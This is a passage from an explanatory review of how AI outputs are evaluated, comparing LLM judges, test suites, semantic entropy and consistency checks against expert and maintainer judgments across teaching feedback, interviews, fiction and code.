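Three of four experts pick C, because A and B both ask for evidence. The fourth picks A, because only A asks the student to reorganise anything.

An LLM judge can answer the same question several times, which gives percentages of its own. BLEU and embeddings produce only a similarity score for each pair of comments, so Nam and colleagues convert the scores. The more alike A and B are, the more likely C is to be the odd one out:

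P(C is the odd one) = sim(A, B) / (sim(A, B) + sim(A, C) + sim(B, C))

They then measure how far these percentages (q) are from the experts' (p), using the Hellinger distance:

H = √(1 − √(p_A × q_A) − √(p_B × q_B) − √(p_C × q_C))

The distance is 0 if the two sets of percentages are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In the table, the judge picks C every time. A and C have the most similar embeddings (0.80) because both are polite. The similarity is 0.75 for B and C and 0.70 for A and B.

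| | A | B | C | Distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0 |
| LLM judge | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.37 |
| Embeddings | 33% | 36% | 31% | 0.48 |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.46 |

The judge agrees with most of the experts but still has a distance of 0.37, because it never picks the fourth expert's choice.

### How the measures compared with teachers

Nam and colleagues used two collections of comments. In one, eleven maths teachers and two models wrote notes on what students understood in four lessons, and ten other maths educators made 640 odd-one-out choices. In the other, English teachers and four models commented on 18 student essays, and seven experts made 458 such choices. The researchers tested 36 measures, including topic models, which describe each text as a mixture of topics and compare the mixtures.

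| Measure | Maths notes | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Topic model (LDA) | 0.639 | 0.476 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| GPT-4.1 scoring the similarity of each pair | 0.624 | 0.452 |
| GPT-4.1 picking the odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 |

Nam and colleagues report that the LLM judge improved on the other methods by 11% on the maths notes and 18% on the essay feedback. They still consider it too far from the experts to replace them.

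Part of the judge's lead comes from the format of its answers. Comments on the same essay tend to get similar embedding scores, so the converted scores are close to guessing even when they rank the pairs correctly. If the embeddings in the example had correctly given A and B the highest similarity, with scores of 0.80, 0.72 and 0.70, their distance would still have been 0.44. GPT-4.1 also lost most of its lead when it had to score pairs. On the essay feedback, reprocessing the embeddings brought the best of them to 0.415, which cuts the judge's lead to about 10%. But a related method made embeddings worse than guessing on the maths notes.

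The lead also depended on the judge's settings. On the essay feedback, GPT-4.1's distance rose from 0.374 to 0.444 under a setting that makes its answers more random, and to 0.455 when its instructions included more background. Both distances are about the same as BLEU's.

Guessing gets a distance of exactly 0.650 when it is compared with a single expert's choice. It got that distance on the maths notes, so each set of notes seems to have had either one expert verdict or a unanimous one. The maths results therefore cannot be used to measure how much the experts differed. On the essay feedback, guessing had a lower distance because the experts often disagreed.

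Experts also rated how hard each choice was. Guessing would match the majority of experts 33% of the time. GPT-4.1 matched it on about 70% of the easy choices in both collections. On the hard choices, it matched 25% of the time for essay feedback and either 35% or 44% of the time for maths notes (the paper gives both figures).

In a test on one pair of maths notes, the LLM judges were less affected by style than embeddings were. Nam and colleagues rewrote both notes more formally, for example changing "10x10" to "10 multiplied by 10". The notes' embedding similarity rose by between 17% and 82%, depending on the model, while the LLM judges' scores changed by 5% or less.

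Models can be used to find comments that an expert should read. GPT-4.1 identified 87% of the most unusual maths notes and 62% of the most unusual essay feedback, compared with about 25% by chance. But an unusual comment may be the most helpful one, and a model that repeats what most teachers write may repeat their mistakes.

### Interpreting what a teacher meant

Researchers who analyse interviews face a related problem, because a good interpretation has to go beyond the speaker's words. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave five models 712 excerpts from interviews with eight maths teachers. Each model wrote one sentence per excerpt on what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged all 3,560 sentences using ready-made criteria from Amazon's Bedrock service.

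Four trained people rated a sample of 60 sentences from 1 to 5 for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three of them rating each sentence. The intraclass correlation was only 0.49 to 0.55 for a single rater but 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three, so the researchers compared the judge with the averages.

| Model | Human score | Human rank | Judge's score | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.05 | 1 | 4.82 | 3 |
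| Qwen 3 32B | 3.94 | 2 | 4.94 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.78 | 3 | 4.92 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.58 | 4 | 4.14 | 5 |
| Command R+ | 3.48 | 5 | 4.54 | 4 |

The Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.60, but with five models a correlation that high often occurs by chance (p = 0.28). The judge scored every model higher than people did, by 0.91 points on average. The human averages are also imprecise, because each covers only 12 sentences, while the judge's cover all 712.

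Han and colleagues conclude that a judge can eliminate weak models before people examine the rest, since both rankings put the same two models last. However, many of Gemini's sentences broke off in the middle, which suggests a technical fault in how the researchers ran it. People still rated Gemini third for accuracy, so eliminating it could have excluded a good interpreter because of a fault that might have been fixable.

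On single sentences, the judge tended to mark down inferences that people accepted and reward claims that people rated poorly. One speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the speaker was astonished. People gave this 4.89, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not stated any astonishment. Another speaker said only, "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model described extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this 5, while people gave it 2.22. The judge's coherence scores did not help find such errors, because the judge gave 59 of the 60 sentences the top score.

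### Fiction: writers, readers and judges

Judging fiction leaves more room for taste than judging an interpretation of an interview, which can at least contradict what the speaker meant. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) divides creativity into 14 yes-or-no tests to make it easier to grade, grouped under fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Ten creative writers applied the tests to 48 stories by professional authors and models. The professionals' stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the models'. LLM judges also applied the tests, but none of their results correlated positively with the writers'.

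Two years later, LLM judges did much better against a different standard, the preferences of Reddit readers. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best ready-made judge, agreed with the readers on 73% of pairs, and models trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%. The judges had improved since 2023, but matching Reddit readers is also a different task from matching professional writers.

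*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared how writers and ordinary readers judged the same texts. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. Three writers and five ordinary readers compared each human passage with a model's, without knowing which was which, and each group's preference was its majority vote. No writer judged their own work. The table shows how often each group preferred the human passage.

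| | Writers | Ordinary readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models (150 pairs) | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Quality, fine-tuned model (90 pairs) | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Closeness to the author's style, prompted models | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 18.9% | 20.0% |

An evaluator who asked only ordinary readers would have concluded that the prompted models already wrote about as well as trained writers. According to the paper's abstract, readers consistently preferred AI writing, but a 56% to 44% split over 150 pairs could be due to chance. After fine-tuning, both groups clearly preferred the model's passages. The writers had therefore objected to how the first models wrote, and an evaluator can't use human authorship as a proxy for quality.

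The writers agreed with one another far more than the readers did, with a kappa on quality of 0.41 to 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for the readers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon take this as a reason to recruit experts. But the writers were all between 25 and 35 and had similar training, so they may have learned the same taste. A publisher who wants to know what will sell may care more about the readers' judgments, even though the readers agree so little.

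The two groups also gave different reasons. Readers praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author known for them. Writers more often discussed the narrator's voice and particular images, and quoted the lines they meant. One writer, however, later admitted to looking mainly for readability and perhaps choosing the easier passage over the more original one.

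More recent evidence on LLM judges is discouraging. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared LLM judges' scores with human ratings of stories written by people. For surprise, Kendall's tau was 0.01, so the judges' scores were almost unrelated to the human ratings. The correlations for seven other qualities were statistically significant but weak. The judges may be unable to recognise what surprises readers, but readers may also be surprised by different things, in which case no single score could match them all.

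### When more than one grade is defensible

Researchers usually treat disagreement between graders as noise and take the majority vote as the correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong LLM judge. Rating indeterminacy means that a grader could reasonably give an output more than one grade, because the criteria allow several interpretations.

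Suppose ten teachers decide whether comment B, "Says who? Show me some proof!", is rude. Two would accept only "rude", three would accept only "not rude", and five think either answer is defensible. Those five must choose one, so they give the commenter the benefit of the doubt and answer "not rude". The result is 8 to 2 for "not rude", although seven of the ten would have accepted "rude".

Another comment could get the same 8 to 2 vote because eight teachers consider it clearly polite, and the votes would not distinguish the two comments. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal which answers people would accept only if the task is so well specified that each person would accept exactly one.

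This can reverse a comparison of judges. Suppose 100 comments include 60 clear cases and 40 on which most teachers would accept either answer.

| | Clear cases right | Contested cases matching the majority vote | Agreement with the majority vote | Answers most teachers would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 70% | 100% |
| Judge 2 | 45 of 60 | 35 of 40 | 80% | 85% |

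Judge 2 scores higher on the usual measure because it resolves contested cases as the teachers do when forced to choose. But it makes 15 clear mistakes, while Judge 1 makes none. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement could give results up to 31% worse than using their method.

One case study used online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who chose that option would also have accepted "toxic". Of five judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the majority vote. It was also the best at deciding which comments to filter out if at most 20% of those people would have accepted "toxic". At 30%, Mistral Small was better and made the right decision on 84% of comments, compared with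 55% for Claude.

Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 6% to 100% as the assumed share rose from 0 to 40%, as it would if the model flagged nearly every comment, so the higher accuracy does not make it a good filter. But the evaluator's choice between the two judges depended on something the original raters never had a chance to express.

### Keeping the range of expert views

The alternative is to ask experts for every grade they would defend and record the share who accept each one. For comment B, the shares are 0.7 for "rude" and 0.8 for "not rude", which add up to more than 1 because half the teachers accept both. The judge answers the same question several times, and the evaluator calculates the average squared difference between its shares and the experts'. A judge with shares of 0.6 and 0.9 has an error of 0.01, while a judge that accepts only "not rude" has an error of 0.265.

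If only forced choices are available, an evaluator can still keep the 80% to 20% split instead of reducing it to one label, but this requires several experts per output. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested. Clear instructions also helped. When each item had only one defensible answer, a single rating was as useful as three on an ambiguous task. Evaluators can therefore save expert time by first removing ambiguity that comes from vague criteria. For example, teachers may disagree less about "Would this comment embarrass a student if the teacher read it aloud?" than about "Is it rude?"

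Keeping every view also keeps mistakes. The Thai bar examiner who marked an answer far lower than two colleagues did may have been strict or mistaken, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Written reasons help, as they did with the dietitians. Some decisions also need a single answer. A school has to either show comment B to the student or withhold it, so it might withhold any comment that at least half of teachers would accept as rude. The range of views can also be used to test whether a judge could stand in for one of several experts, as a later section explains.

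### When a human evaluation does not repeat

Whole studies can also disagree with one another. In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) examined three published human evaluations, each of which other teams had repeated twice using closely matched procedures. The table shows the Pearson correlation between the original system-level scores and those from each repeat.

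| Texts | Quality rated | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of fact-checks | Coverage | 1.00 | −0.54 |
| Summaries of meetings | Informativeness | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Summaries of basketball games | Coherence | 0.93 | −0.57 |
| Summaries of basketball games | Lack of repetition | 0.87 | −0.62 |
| Summaries of basketball games | Grammar | 0.91 | −0.42 |

In each case, one repeat confirmed the original ranking and the other contradicted it. For the basketball summaries, a simple template-filling program ranked last on every quality in the original study and first on every quality in the second repeat. The correlations are imprecise because the fact-checking study had only three systems, but a developer relying on the wrong repeat would have picked a worse system.

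Huidrom and Belz then had groups of open models, such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, do the same ratings. The results from all twelve groups agreed with the original study and the repeat that had confirmed it, though less clearly on grammar. Huidrom and Belz suggest that the contradictory repeats may contain mistakes. Scores matched to the wrong texts could explain a correlation near zero, and a reversed scale could explain a negative one. An unusual sample of raters is another possibility.

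The evidence from the models is weaker than their correlations suggest. On the meeting summaries, the nine groups' ratings correlated with the original scores at 0.89 to 0.97. But one of the seven "systems" was a set of summaries written by people, which nearly everyone rated far above the rest. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published scores are only 0.21 to 0.57, while the human repeat that confirmed the original still reaches 0.88. Outliers had inflated BLEU's correlations in the same way.

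*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that LLM judges also give the same text different scores from run to run. Huidrom and Belz reduced this variation by averaging three runs. But averaging does not remove a bias that the models share with one group of people. If writers had rated Chakrabarty and Dhillon's passages in one study and ordinary readers had rated them in another, the results would have conflicted even if neither study contained a mistake. If LLM judges had agreed with the readers, that would have shown only that their ratings matched the readers' preferences.

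When human studies conflict, models' verdicts are therefore better used to choose which study to re-examine than to decide which is right. Someone can then check the raw data for a reversed scale or mismatched scores. An evaluator with only one set of human scores won't see a conflict that prompts this check, so it is worth having a second group of experts re-grade at least a sample before using the scores to test a judge.

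## Grading with no expert labels: tests, consistency and agreement among models

Many evaluators have no expert grades. They can run automatic tests on whatever a program can check, see whether a model gives the same answer every time, or see whether several models agree. These methods are inexpensive, but any of them can give bad work a good grade.

### Software that passes its tests

Software is the easiest professional work to check by program. Programmers who fix a bug usually write tests, which are short programs that run the corrected code and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects, reuses these tests. A model reads a description of the problem and writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), which counts as correct if it passes the tests. In a real project, a patch also has to satisfy a maintainer, who decides which changes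 to merge. Using the tests as a proxy for the maintainer assumes that a patch that works is also well written.

*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared passing the tests with being ready to merge on 18 tasks from two large software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers, who were not maintainers of the projects, then read 15 of its patches and considered none of them ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. Even if half of all test-passing patches were good enough to merge, a sample of four would include none of them about 6% of the time.

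The faults that METR found are more informative than the total.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the main function worked, but patches that passed had most other faults about as often as patches that failed. The percentages are rough because there were so few patches, but they don't support the assumption that working code is also well written. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a passing patch. The maintainers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks themselves, so even these patches could have saved time.

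### What maintainers accepted

In a larger comparison by METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know which patches were human-written, and they accepted only 68% of those.

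METR used this 68% to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of the model's patches accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. The models' adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had poor code quality, but others broke a different part of the program or did not solve the problem.

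The adjustment is approximate. If the maintainers recognised some of the human patches, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. Each model also had only one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer's comments, although human contributors usually can, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do.

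The tests also did not show a difference in code quality between models. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 61, 60 and 63 of the 95 tasks, nearly a tie, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not have revealed this.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that is just as good. In METR's sample, maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks, and this had happened on only one. But those tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for unfair tests, so the problem may be more common elsewhere.

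### FrontierCode: checking more of what maintainers want

One response is to extend the automatic checks to more of the qualities that maintainers care about. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and the criteria for each one. The criteria use several kinds of check:

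| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the patch work? | A program runs tests on it. |
| Are the model's own tests any use? | A program runs them on the original faulty code, where they should fail. |
| Does the patch change only what it needs to? | A program limits which files and how many lines it can change. |
| Does a valid but unusual solution pass? | A language model adapts details of the tests, such as function names, to fit it. |
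| Is the code readable and in keeping with the project? | An LLM judge reviews it. |

Some criteria are "blockers", meaning a maintainer would refuse a patch for missing just one of them. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

Ordinary tests can miss flaws in how code is written. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a new function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. For warnings several lines long, it used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program's output was correct, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed where the new function sends its warnings, lines from the same warning would end up in different places. The task's author had made this flaw a blocker.

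Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as whether a model that fixes a bug also finds the same bug in neighbouring code. The table shows some of the scores for versions 1.1 and 2.0.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
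| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared. The tasks and the criteria changed together, so the scores don't show which change caused the drop.

FrontierCode still relies on experts, who do their work in advance, as physicians did for HealthBench. Its developers spent more than 40 hours on each task. It is also hard to tell how well the scores match maintainers' decisions on new patches, because Lu and colleagues give no rate of agreement. They report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but describe it in one place as fewer wrong solutions accepted and in another as fewer misclassifications of both kinds, wrong solutions accepted and correct ones rejected.

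A merged patch is also an imperfect standard. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, partly because reviewers found mistakes in the merged patches. In one case, an AI agent checking the tasks found a security hole in a project's own code.

### Semantic entropy

An evaluator with no answer key can ask a model the same factual question several times. A model that is guessing will often give different answers, because it chooses its words partly at random. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure of this variation that ignores differences in wording.

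Suppose a model answers the question "Which vitamin reverses the effect of warfarin?" five times: "Vitamin K", "It is vitamin K", "Doctors use vitamin K", "Vitamin C" and "Vitamin E". A second model sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, so "a vitamin" would not join the vitamin K group, because it does not imply vitamin K. Here the groups contain three answers, one and one. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false statements, gives the formula, in which pₖ is the share of answers in group k:

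semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … )

For the five answers, this is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.95. The table compares this value with those for other sets of five answers.

| Five answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Five different vitamins | 1.61 |
| Vitamin K three times, vitamin C, vitamin E | 0.95 |
| Vitamin K five times | 0 |
| Vitamin C five times | 0 |

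Without the grouping, five different wordings of "vitamin K" would score 1.61, the same as five different vitamins. The last row shows the measure's main weakness, which is that a model that always gives the wrong answer, vitamin C, gets the same score as one that is always right. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that the measure reflects how likely an answer is compared with the model's other possible answers, not how likely it is to be true. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch only false answers that are also arbitrary, which they call confabulations. A model that has learned something false from its training data will usually repeat it.

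### How often models are consistently wrong

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how many errors semantic entropy misses because the sampled answers all have the same meaning. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, this happened for 39% of the questions the model got wrong. On summaries of financial documents, the figure was 99%, so semantic entropy gave almost no warning. The share depends heavily on the task, and an evaluator without an answer key can't tell whether it is high or low.

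*From Tokens to Semantics* also measured the model's certainty using the probabilities it had given to individual words. On six of the seven datasets, the model was typically less certain when it was consistently wrong than when it was consistently right. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the consistent errors looked more certain than the typical correct answer.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested whether consistency could separate right from wrong answers among those a model was very confident about. The AUC, which the section on specialist questions used to measure judges, was 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model, where guessing gives 0.5. This was a hard test because it left out the less confident answers, which are most likely to change from one attempt to the next. But users are least likely to notice errors when the model is confident.

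Entropy is also harder to interpret for open-ended tasks. Five sound diet plans for the same patient would differ in meaning, so their entropy would be high even if a dietitian approved of them all. An evaluator could take single factual claims from a plan, such as how much salt a food contains, and ask the model about each one several times. This would test the facts in the plan but not whether the patient could follow it.

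### Checking whether a judge contradicts itself

Repeated comparisons can also test an LLM judge without expert labels. If the judge's verdict changes when the answers are shown in a different order, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong. The same is true if it prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test for both kinds of contradiction. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and a judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The table shows how often reversing the order changed the verdict.

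| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both fail in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the detailed results show a much higher figure for GPT-5 Chat. The row for people is not a fair comparison with the model judges, because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people. The figure therefore includes ordinary disagreement between them, and one person judging both orders might have been far more consistent.

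Judges with more order reversals on this test also tend to be less accurate. Across 13 judges, the reversal rate had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the error rate on LLMBar, a set of human-labelled pairs in which the worse answer looks attractive. On RewardBench 2, another labelled set, the correlation was 0.89. The judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these correlations mainly show that the test can identify weak judges, and using it to choose between two good ones is harder.

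When a judge wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair of answers, its verdicts reversed 16% less often when the answers were swapped. Feng and colleagues infer that without a fixed rubric, judges change their criteria depending on which answers they see. But earlier studies found that rubrics written by models are often poor, so the judge may just be applying the wrong criteria more consistently.

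A contradiction proves that a judge has made an error, but consistency doesn't prove that its judgments are right. A judge that always picked the longer answer would pass both of these checks. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a less extreme case, in which two small, old judges each scored 300 replies three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97% of replies, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92%. Their Pearson correlations with the average scores of nine people were only 0.28 and 0.34. The people agreed with one another very closely, so disagreement among them can't explain the low correlations. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

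### Ranking models by their judgments of one another

Comparing different models can expose errors that one model makes every time. Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, proposed a way to rank models using only their verdicts on one another. In each group of three, every model compares the work of the other two, and the model that both others rate worse comes last.

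Suppose A is the best of three models and C the worst.

| Judge | Compares | Worse model, honest errors | Worse model, shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | C | C |
| B | A and C | C | A |
| C | A and B | A | A |
| Comes last | | C | A |

C's mistake in the third column doesn't matter because C has no vote on itself. The method needs only the two better models to recognise the worst one, just as an expert and a competent amateur can both spot a beginner. Repeating the comparison with other groups of three produces a full ranking. In tests on summaries, multiple-choice questions and dialogue, Dhurandhar and colleagues recovered rankings close to the true ones.

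Judges can make many mistakes and still identify the worse model if those mistakes are random. A judge that correctly picks the worse output on 70% of requests will almost certainly identify the worse model over 100 requests. In the last column, however, B and C have similar training and prefer each other's style, so they vote out the best model. If B prefers C's work on 60% of requests, adding requests makes the wrong result more likely.

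### Shared errors

The same problem affects any method that treats agreement as a sign of quality. Suppose three judges each give the right pass-or-fail verdict on 80% of outputs, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of outputs and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time.

Now suppose the judges share a misconception that makes all of them wrong on 15% of outputs. On the rest, their errors are independent and rare enough that each judge is still right 80% of the time overall. They now agree on 86% of outputs instead of 52%, but a unanimous verdict is right only 83% of the time. Agreement has become more common and much less informative, although each judge is as accurate as before.

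Language models do share errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models choose the same answer beyond what their accuracy would predict. If the models are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, and their errors are independent, then:

expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

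Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right should agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they agree on 75%, they reach (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or a little over a quarter, of the possible agreement beyond chance, calculated as in kappa. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by using the probabilities that the models give to each option.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, and that LLM judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Self-preference can therefore extend to similar models from other developers. As a result, a panel of judges from several companies provides fewer independent opinions than it has judges, and the problem may grow as models improve.

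### Three judges and 105,600 gradings

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) tested how much agreement between strong judges means. Thirty-two models each responded to 100 writing tasks, from fiction to financial documents. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each graded every response at 11 randomness settings, for a total of 105,600 gradings.

The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.99. On single outputs, the Pearson correlation between two judges averaged 0.72, and the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was 0.67. Agreement was again higher at the system level than at the item level, and the choice of models widened the gap. Eight of the 32 were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The worst of these averaged 1.2 out of 10, while the best of the 32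 averaged 7.8, so most of the ranking was easy.

The judges agreed less about the better models' outputs. Song and colleagues believe this is because judges rely on surface features, such as formatting and a confident tone, which are enough to identify bad writing but not to distinguish good from excellent. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that a strong model's outputs may vary less in quality. The correlation would then fall even if the judges did as well as before.

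One example supports their explanation more directly. A model wrote an investor pitch for a company offering paid after-school tutoring in China. Gemini gave it 9.9 and Claude 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. None of the judges accounted for China's 2021 ban on that kind of business. When Song and colleagues made each judge write down relevant knowledge before creating its own rubric, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

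They then tested how much agreement depends on the rubric, using outputs from two of the models.

| What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1's outputs | Qwen3-235B's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each judge wrote its own rubric | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Five headings, such as "style" and "structure" | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A complete rubric written by Claude | 0.61 | 0.65 |

When judges shared only the rubric's headings, the average correlation between them rose from 0.24 to 0.62 across the two models. That increase of 0.38 is about 62% of the new average, which appears to be the source of the paper's claim that rubric structure accounts for 62% of agreement. The percentage applies only to this experiment, not to LLM judges in general. Sharing a complete rubric added little for one model and slightly reduced agreement for the other.

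Song and colleagues conclude that much of the agreement reported in other studies comes from the shared rubric rather than a shared understanding of quality. But some disagreement is to be expected when judges use separate rubrics. Two teachers would disagree if one graded an essay on its argument and the other on its spelling. Giving them the same criteria would bring their grades closer because they would be grading the same qualities.

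The study had no human grades, so we can't tell from it which rubrics produced better verdicts. Making the judges use their knowledge lowered agreement overall but raised it on academic and educational writing. Claude's lower score for the tutoring pitch was clearly an improvement, because we can check it against a law. When two judges write separate rubrics for a horror story and score it differently, only readers or writers could say which score is closer to the one they would give.

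## Using a small set of expert labels to test and correct a judge

Even 100 expert labels can reveal errors that agreement among models cannot. An evaluator can use the labels to test whether a judge grades about as well as another expert would, and to correct the pass rate that the judge gives a model. But a judge saves fewer labels than an evaluator might expect from how cheap it is to run, especially when it grades models stronger than itself.

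### Testing whether a judge could replace an expert

Earlier sections compared a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another, but that comparison doesn't show how small a gap is acceptable or whether the gap is due to chance. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three people who have graded the same outputs. Suppose pharmacists A, B and C and an LLM judge each pass or fail 100 replies.

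1. Leave out pharmacist A. For each reply, check whether A or the judge agrees with more of the other two pharmacists.
2. Calculate how often each did at least as well as the other, counting ties for both. If the judge did better on 10 replies, A did better on 18 and they tied on 72, the judge's share is 82% and A's is 90%.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from A's share because experts cost so much more than a judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. With 0.2, A's share falls to 70%.
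4. The judge beats A if its share is significantly higher than A's reduced share. Here it is (p ≈ 0.01).
5. Do the same for B and C, and correct for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

A judge can beat an expert in this test even if it is the worse grader. Pharmacist A agreed with her colleagues more often than the judge did, and the judge would not have beaten her with an allowance of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues found that almost all judges failed when the allowance was below 0.05 and passed when it was above 0.3, so an evaluator should choose the allowance before seeing the results.

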